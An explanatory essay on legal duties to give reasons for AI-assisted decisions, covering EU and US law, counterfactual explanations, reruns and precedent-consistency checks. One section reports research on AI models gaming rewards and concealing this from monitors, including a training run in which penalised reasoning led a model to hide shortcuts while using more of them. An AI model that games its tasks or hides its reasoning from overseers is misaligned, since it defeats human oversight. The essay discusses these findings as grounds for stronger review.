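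Other scholars read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring human deliberation. The Act requires agencies to issue a rule and its explanation "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", which means the public's comments. On this reading, producing a reply to a comment doesn't amount to considering it, which only a person can do. A 1936 Supreme Court ruling, from earlier in the stockyards dispute, supports their case. The Court said that "the one who decides must hear", so the Secretary of Agriculture could not set fees without considering the evidence himself. But the Court did let his subordinates sift and analyse that evidence, and it was applying a statute that required a full hearing, so a court might not extend the principle to comments on a general rule.

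Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger warned in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that officials who buy a machine-learning system may adopt policy choices built into its design without realising there was anything to decide. The same could happen with a drafting tool. If Gemini proposed a ten-year transition period because many older rules have one, an official might approve it without considering five years.

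The case for looking only at stated reasons was stronger when reasons took effort to write. In *State Farm*, the agency's silence about airbags was good evidence that it had not thought about them. An agency could now easily use AI to write a page each on airbags and twenty other alternatives without anyone at the agency considering them. It could also answer every public comment, avoiding the failure the Supreme Court found in *Ohio v. EPA*. A court could still reject a false fact or a bad argument, but a complete explanation would no longer be much evidence that somebody had examined the problem.

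*Chenery* also helps the stated-reasons view less than it first appears to, because its purpose is to leave the decision with the agency that Congress chose. An explanation that no official read before publication seems to record the agency's judgment no better than a judge's afterthought would. This would imply a modest requirement that the official whom Congress put in charge, or someone properly acting for that official, read the reasons and be prepared to defend them. McMahon's holding that McDonald's signature did not turn DOGE's decision into NEH's offers some support. That support is limited because other people had overruled McDonald, whereas an official who signs a machine's draft unread has at least chosen to sign it.

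Such a requirement would be hard to enforce because courts apply a presumption of regularity and agencies can usually keep internal drafts out of the record. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a question to an AI system is part of drafting, and so private, or part of what the agency considered. Fox's questions were easy to classify because he used the answers to sort grants. A request to "improve this paragraph" would be easier to keep private than a request to choose between two policies.

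### What a person can demand under EU law

EU law gives people rights to an explanation of some automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

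Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check indicated that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the check, relied on trade secrecy and gave her little information about how it reached this result. The Vienna court that heard her case also suspected that the information she did receive was wrong, because it suggested that her credit was good.

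The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. They linked this right with Article 22, since people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding why it was made.

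The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company making this claim must show the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austrian law could not set a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

Suppose Rosa applies for a market pitch in Lille, and the town uses a program that scores applicants and automatically rejects anyone below 60. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, the town might tell her that she scored 55 and that three more years of residence would have raised her score to 61. This is more useful than being told she is "unsuitable", because she can object that residence has nothing to do with running a clean stall, or correct the town's record of her residence if it is wrong. But she still hasn't received a justification, because the town hasn't explained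 why it thinks residence should count.

Her right also depends on how much a human took part. If an official really considers each application and uses the score as one piece of evidence, the decision is not *solely* automated. A token check at the end shouldn't be enough to avoid Article 22, though a person outside the town hall will struggle to tell a token check from a real one. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Without this ruling, a credit agency could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could have said that it knew nothing about the calculation.

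Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further by covering decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. Someone who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the user of the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is limited to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and covers most of them, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum. Market-stall licences aren't on the list. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

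Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The delayed rules are in the Act's third chapter, which includes the definition of a high-risk system. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so someone refused a job could argue that the right already exists. The employer could answer that a right concerning high-risk systems has no effect until the definition applies in December 2027.

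| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | General duty on EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Fully automated ones with serious effects | Those based on output from most listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | All legal acts, with or without AI |
| What must the person learn? | How the system used their data to reach the result | What the system did and the main elements of the decision | The grounds for the decision |
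| Must the person ask? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Does the general duty cover AI-assisted decisions?

The general duty to give reasons in Article 296 of the EU treaty makes no exception for decisions reached with AI. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck bring this duty into a debate about automated decisions that had mostly focused on the GDPR. The duty matters especially for decisions by the EU's own bodies because the GDPR doesn't govern them, although a parallel regulation gives people similar data-protection rights.

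The general duty to give reasons applies in cases that data-protection law doesn't cover. A company has no personal data, so it can't use the GDPR to find out why an algorithm led the Commission to refuse it a subsidy, but it can demand a statement of reasons. The duty also applies when an official takes the final decision. The institution has to give grounds that support the decision, as well as explain how a system processed the data.

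The law is less clear about how much an institution must write about the AI system itself. If an official relies on a document that AI found, the reasons can cite the document. But if the official relies on a risk score, the recipient learns almost nothing from "the system rated you high risk". An unexplained score seems unlikely to meet the Court of Justice's standard test for a statement of reasons.

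In the Munich microscope case, the Commission had always followed its experts. An official who always follows a model's recommendation is in much the same position. A challenger could ask what evidence the institution had that the model was suitable for this kind of case, and whether anyone had examined the features that made this case unusual. A judge could assess the answers without understanding how the model works internally.

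In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court treated opaque AI as a threat to judicial protection. The case concerned computer checks on air passengers' data to detect terrorism and serious crime. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, who then couldn't challenge the result effectively. The ruling suggests that an institution that owes reasons will have a poor defence if it says that nobody can explain its system's result. It is not a general ban on AI that is hard to interpret, since the Court was interpreting a directive that required the criteria to be fixed in advance.

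National courts have reached similar conclusions from general administrative law. In 2019 Italy's Council of State considered an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools, sometimes far from the places they had asked for. The judges accepted that automation could suit such a large, repetitive task, but held that people must be able to learn how the algorithm worked and that a court must be able to review it fully, much as it would any other rule the ministry had applied.

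### Judgments drafted with AI

Courts have already reviewed judgments written largely by someone other than the judge. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a case about a baby's brain damage, the trial judge had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the winning side's written argument. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved of the practice but held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The losing side had to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not put his mind to the issues.

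The same test could apply to a judgment written with AI. It would be difficult to meet, because courts presume that judges have done their work, and a losing party usually can't find out how a judge prepared a ruling. In *Cojocaru* the lawyers could compare the judgment with a document they already had, but nobody outside the judge's office would have a copy of a chatbot's draft.

The text of a ruling sometimes shows that a judge didn't check what an AI tool wrote. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. The judges later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used a similar tool, Perplexity, in the other. The lawyers could find these mistakes because the judges had published reasons with citations to check. A one-sentence order could have rested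 on the same invented quotations without anyone noticing. As better tools make fewer such mistakes, readers will be less able to tell from the text that a judge didn't check it.

Some judges disclose their use of AI voluntarily. In 2024 a Dutch judge deciding a dispute between neighbours over shaded solar panels wrote that he had used ChatGPT to estimate how long the panels would last. The losing side at least knew which figure to dispute and where it came from. Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge in England, said in 2025 that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents in a dispute about disclosure, but stressed that he had made the decision himself. Under guidance for England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name but generally don't have to describe how they prepared it.

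Disclosure matters little to the losing party if a judge used AI only to correct the grammar of a finished judgment. It matters more if the system summarised evidence that the judge never read, because the party needs to know this to argue that the summary left something out. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its high-risk list includes systems that help judges research the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts, but not purely administrative tools such as translation. Once the Act's rules fully apply, a party may therefore be able to ask a court what part a high-risk system played in the decision, though courts may resist this as an intrusion on their independence.

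It also matters whether the judge decides before consulting AI. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling about an autistic boy's medical costs, in which a judge in Cartagena had quoted answers from ChatGPT. The court found no violation of the right to a fair process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the chatbot. That order protects the judge's independence from AI, but deciding first is less reassuring when the judge then leaves the justification to AI. In Liu's experiments, delegating the writing made bias worse. A judge who asks a chatbot to write a ruling will also rarely discover that the ruling "won't write", because the chatbot can produce a plausible draft for either side.

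## Can an AI system give reasons that a reviewer can test?

Suppose the town replaces its licensing officer with a language model. A clerk enters Rosa's application, and the model returns a refusal with a well-written letter about the 2022 revocation. Rosa wants to know whether the letter gives the actual reason for the refusal.

The town could give her an account of what caused the refusal, but someone would have to produce it by testing the system, for instance by changing one fact in her application and running it again, or by studying the computations inside the model. The letter is a justification written for the reader, and it could be sound without describing what caused the output. Many models also write pages of reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text in the same way as the letter, and the answer may not depend on it,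 even though the text looks like a record of deliberation.

These materials help with different challenges:

| Kind of challenge | Account of causes | Justification | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Shows whether correcting the fact changes the result | Names the fact, so Rosa can check it | May reveal a misread document |
| Irrelevant feature | Best evidence: change only that feature | Helps only if the letter mentions it | May mention it |
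| Ignored feature | Suggestive, if even large changes to the feature never alter the result | Shows a gap in the letter | Shows whether the feature came up |
| Conflict with an earlier decision | Run the earlier application through the same system | Supplies the reason to compare | Little help |
| Unanswered argument | Little help, since an argument can have an effect without getting an answer | Shows whether the letter answers it | May contain an answer that the letter left out |
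| Stated reason that was not the operative one | Best evidence: remove the stated reason and see whether the refusal survives | Supplies the claim to test | Useful if it contradicts the letter |

A reviewer can test whether the revocation is a pretext by deleting it from Rosa's application. If the model still refuses her, the revocation wasn't necessary to the result, but it may have been one of two grounds that were each enough, like the two grounds in *Mullen v Barr*. The reviewer should therefore also add a revocation to the application of a trader who got a licence. If the model still grants that licence, the revocation probably has little effect on its decisions.

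### Changing one fact at a time

The town in Lille might tell Rosa that three more years of residence would have changed her result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which almost anyone can understand and which requires no access to the model's internals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether such explanations help people overturn a decision as well as plan a better application. To plan, Rosa needs to know about things she can change, but to overturn the refusal, she needs to know whether it depended on something that shouldn't have counted. That is often something she can't change, such as her age or race.

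One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after automated personality tests. He could use the fact that a better test score would have got him an interview to challenge the rejections, although he would still have to connect the score to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work. It might be equally true that a doctorate would have got him the interview, but that fact wouldn't help him.

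Every refusal has many true counterfactuals, and an employer who chooses which one to disclose can choose a harmless one. Testing features one at a time may also miss discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a non-white woman who would still have been rejected had she been white, or had she been a man, but would have been accepted as a white man. Ruling this out requires testing every combination of suspect features. For *n* features there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so ten features require 1,023 tests. Huang and Grote consider this a serious drawback, but it is less serious if a computer runs the tests and reports only those that changed the result.

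Counterfactuals are a clumsy way to find errors in the data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. If the bank tells her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she will notice the error, because her actual ratio is already lower. But the bank might tell her about a different factor instead. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

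A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about one person. For example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation given is that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. This makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation contains the information he needs to contest the prediction, but only someone who knows some medicine would recognize it.

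Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, a limited number of times, with help from a case worker. Without the limit, someone could ask enough questions to reconstruct the model or infer private data about other people. Rosa might ask how the result would change without the revocation, then with ten years' residence, then without her waste-collection contract. A case worker who had seen many refusals could help her choose which question to ask first.

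They ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. That seems the right standard for a rerun. If ten years' residence would have changed the result, Rosa has shown that residence mattered, but a reviewer still has to decide whether it should have. They also assume that no human is involved in the decision. If an officer reads the model's recommendation and then decides, rerunning the model shows only what recommendation the officer would have read.

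### Does the reasoning text show what drove the answer?

Researchers test an AI system's written reasoning much as Spamann and Klöhn tested judges. They add something that shouldn't affect the answer, see whether it does, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning text of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

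In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first.

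The same model therefore looks unreliable in one study and almost perfect in the other. The hint study measured how often the model failed to mention a known influence, while the paired questions could reveal only contradictions. Newer models have replaced all of these, so Rosa can't learn much about the town's system from the percentages. But they show that she can't assume something had no influence just because the reasoning text doesn't mention it.

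A passage of a model's reasoning that reveals wrongdoing is much better evidence than one that shows no sign of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating on programming tasks. The second model caught far more cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. If the reasoning text in Rosa's case discusses the other stallholders' prices and the letter mentions only waste, she has evidence similar to the internal documents in the census case.

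A model's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their own chains of thought. A model with more control over its written reasoning could more easily keep things out of it. Some reasoning may also never appear as text. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI designed its Astra model to use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

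### What happened when Google's training penalised the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first run.

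If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. The number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, so anyone who counted only those would have thought the model was improving. However, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end, and this was one small run that Google did not use for any production model. Baker and colleagues had found the same effect in a deliberate test. They penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and the model learned to hide the intention and keep cheating.

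Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to anyone who grades stated reasons. Suppose the town retrains its model whenever a refusal letter mentions complaints about a trader's low prices. The letters will probably stop mentioning the complaints, but the town can't tell from them whether the complaints still affect the decisions. To find out, it would have to add complaints to some applications, remove them from others, and compare the decisions.

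Courts put similar pressure on officials when they quash decisions because the stated reasons are bad. The Chinese judges who used precedents without citing them had adapted to a rule about what a judgment may contain. But an official may face only a few such rulings in a career, while a training run can apply the pressure many thousands of times.

It therefore makes sense to grade the decision and the letter and leave the reasoning text alone. This becomes harder if Rosa can use the text to win an appeal, because the town or its supplier then has a motive to clean it up. A rule against this would be hard to enforce, so reviewers should rely more on reruns than on the reasoning text.

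### Testing an output against past decisions

A reviewer can also check whether an output is consistent with earlier decisions, without knowing how the AI system produced it. Under John Horty's reason model, two decisions with opposite outcomes conflict when the facts of each case include every part of the reason given for the other.

Suppose a council uses an AI system to decide claims for an emergency hardship grant. An eviction notice, a recent job loss and young children count in favour of a claim. Savings over £3,000 and a missed interview count against it. A tribunal has decided three appeals, which bind the council:

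| Claimant | In favour | Against | Result | Tribunal's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Eviction notice, young children | Missed interview | Granted | Eviction notice |
| Beth | Job loss | Savings | Refused | Savings |
| Carl | Eviction notice, job loss | Savings | Granted | Eviction notice and job loss together |

Dina now applies. She has an eviction notice and has lost her job, but she also has savings and missed her interview. The system could return any of these decisions:

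| Output for Dina | Consistent with the three appeals? |
|---|---|
| Refuse because of the missed interview | No, it conflicts with Ahmed's case |
| Refuse because of savings | No, it conflicts with Carl's case |
| Refuse because of both | Yes |
| Grant because of the job loss | No, it conflicts with Beth's case |
| Grant because of the eviction notice | Yes |

The tribunal has ranked an eviction notice above a missed interview, and an eviction notice with a job loss above savings. It has never weighed savings and a missed interview together, so the system may cite both and refuse Dina. A human officer could do the same, and Dina would find it hard to show that the combination was an excuse.

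With an AI system, the reviewer can also change the facts and run the claim again. Deleting the missed interview makes Dina's facts the same as Carl's, so a second refusal would contradict the tribunal's decision in his case. It would also show that the system would have refused her without the missed interview. The reviewer can then restore the interview and delete the savings. Only the missed interview now counts against Dina, and Ahmed's case requires a grant. If the system grants the claim both times, the combination of savings and a missed interview made the difference. Dina then has to argue that it shouldn't have, and none of the three appeals will help her.

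This test is stronger because the tribunal gave reasons. If it had granted Ahmed's claim without explanation, Dina, who has no children, couldn't rely on his case.

In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) extend the idea from single decisions to a whole classifier, a program that sorts cases into outcomes. They prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier fits all of them, covers every possible combination of factors, and meets a further condition. The condition is that adding a factor in favour of a successful claim, or removing one against it, must never make the claim fail, and the same must hold in reverse for refusals. The hardship grant has five factors, so a reviewer could run all 32 (2⁵) possible claims in minutes and look for violations, even if the system gave no reasons.

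This condition assumes that a factor always counts the same way, which Jonathan Dancy would deny. If Dina missed her interview because bailiffs were at her door, missing it may be a sign of need. Someone also has to turn each claimant's letters and bank statements into a list of factors. If the AI system does that and leaves something out, the consistency test will not reveal the omission.

### When past decisions conflict

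Suppose the tribunal later refuses a fourth claimant, Ellis, because of savings, although Ellis's facts are the same as Carl's. Any decision the system then makes on those facts will contradict either Carl's decision or Ellis's.

The court hierarchy and the dates of the decisions sometimes remove the conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which six earlier cases are relevant to a new one in the High Court but support different outcomes. Two are excluded because county courts decided them, and another because the Supreme Court overruled it. In the council's case, Ellis's appeal would displace Carl's only if the tribunal has the power to overrule itself.

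The same work treats cases decided in the same week as simultaneous. Neither binds the other, because a judge could not yet have read the other judgment. That excuse is weak for a system that decides four hundred claims in a day, because the council could program it to compare each claim with all the others before sending any letters.

Most of this research is theoretical, and its logic is only a possible basis for verification tools. However, Wijnand van Woerkom and colleagues applied the theory to a real dataset in *Landmarks in Case-Based Reasoning* (2022). They identified what they call landmark cases and used them to describe how well the theory suits different kinds of data.

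Administrative data will often be poorly suited to testing an AI system's reasons against past decisions. A council's old files may list thousands of results without reasons, so a reviewer has to fall back on the weaker a fortiori model, which looks only at facts and results. If two past decisions appear to contradict each other, an officer may have been unfair or may have known something nobody recorded. An AI system trained on the files could reproduce either kind of inconsistency, and a reviewer who treats the files as binding would have no ground for objecting.

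### Language models as judges

When a precedent is clear, a model may follow it more reliably than a judge. In the war-crimes appeal, unlike the judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist judge. They rewrote their instructions in several ways to make it behave more like the human judges, but none worked.

Their later study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the car-accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for the judges.

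These results don't settle whether models would make better judges. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that legal AI should support human judgment rather than try to replicate it. In a later lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models are unlikely to replace judges soon. A judge who ignores a defendant's manner and follows precedent is arguably doing what the law requires, and anyone in Rosa's position would usually prefer that to an officer who dislikes her. But a formalist decider also applies a harsh precedent to someone most people would spare, and it isn't clear what formalism means when the only standard is "suitable".

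The experiments are also narrow, since each tested a few deliberate changes to one dispute. A model that isn't swayed by a war criminal's remorse could still be swayed by an applicant's spelling or surname, and nobody would know without testing for it. Following the precedent also doesn't show that a model's written reasons are the ones that determined its decision.

### Cheap tests and cheap reasons

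Spamann and Klöhn had to compare groups of judges, because a judge who had decided Horvat's appeal would remember it when deciding Vuković's. A model can process both versions of a case without any memory of the first. A reviewer can therefore run the test on Rosa's own case, so she doesn't have to rely on averages from other people's cases.

The reviewer has to run the language model more than once, since it can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the model refuses Rosa in 70 runs out of 100 when the file contains the stallholders' complaints, and in 40 out of 100 when it doesn't. The complaints clearly affect the decision, although no single run could have shown this. The figures also show that Rosa's result depended partly on chance, a problem she could not have discovered from her letter.

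A model can easily write a fluent justification for almost any result, so a long and careful decision letter is little evidence that anyone considered the case.

Because a model can write another letter easily, a reviewer can ask it for the best letter *granting* Rosa a licence. If that letter relies on six years of clean inspections and explains why the collection contract solves the waste problem, the reviewer can check whether the refusal letter addressed either point. If the two letters are equally convincing, the quality of the refusal letter is no reason to uphold the refusal.

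An AI system that the town preserves and lets people test may therefore be easier to challenge than a human officer on some points, especially whether the decision relied on irrelevant features or the stated reason was a pretext. If the town allows no reruns, Rosa is probably worse off than she was with a human officer, because she would have a letter that took no effort to write and no official to question about it.

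### What a challenge procedure needs besides reasons

Dina can challenge the council's decision only if she knows about it. The council should tell her that it has refused her claim, that it used an AI system (the humanities grant recipients learned this about their own case only by suing), and how and by when she can object. The notice should also include the facts the system used, so that Dina can correct any errors, as Aisha could have done. It would be better still to send her those facts before the decision, much as the 1982 Act requires councils to notify traders before refusing a licence.

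The council also has to keep a record that lets someone repeat the decision. The record must include the file exactly as the system received it, the instructions, the model's version and settings, the full output, and any changes staff made afterwards. Without the same version of the model, a rerun tests a different system. The record should also show every run. Otherwise an officer who wanted to refuse Dina could keep running her claim until the system returned a refusal, then file only the last attempt.

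Few claimants will know how to use such a record. Case workers would help, but they cost money, and Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is tolerable. Huang and Grote also warn that better-off people may learn to exploit what explanations reveal about a system. The council could reduce the burden by testing every refusal before sending the letter. It could remove each factor in turn, compare the result with the tribunal's decisions, and pass any conflict to a person. These tests take computer time but very little staff time.

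The last requirement is a reviewer who can change the result, in this case by awarding the grant. If the reviewer can only send the claim back to the same system with the same instructions, Dina will probably be refused again, with a better explanation. A rerun that refuses Dina on Carl's facts should be enough to open a review, and the review should cover the whole claim, including anything the list of factors left out. Because the system will have treated similar claims the same way, the reviewer should also be able to order the council to correct the instructions and reopen the other refusals, including those of people who never complained.
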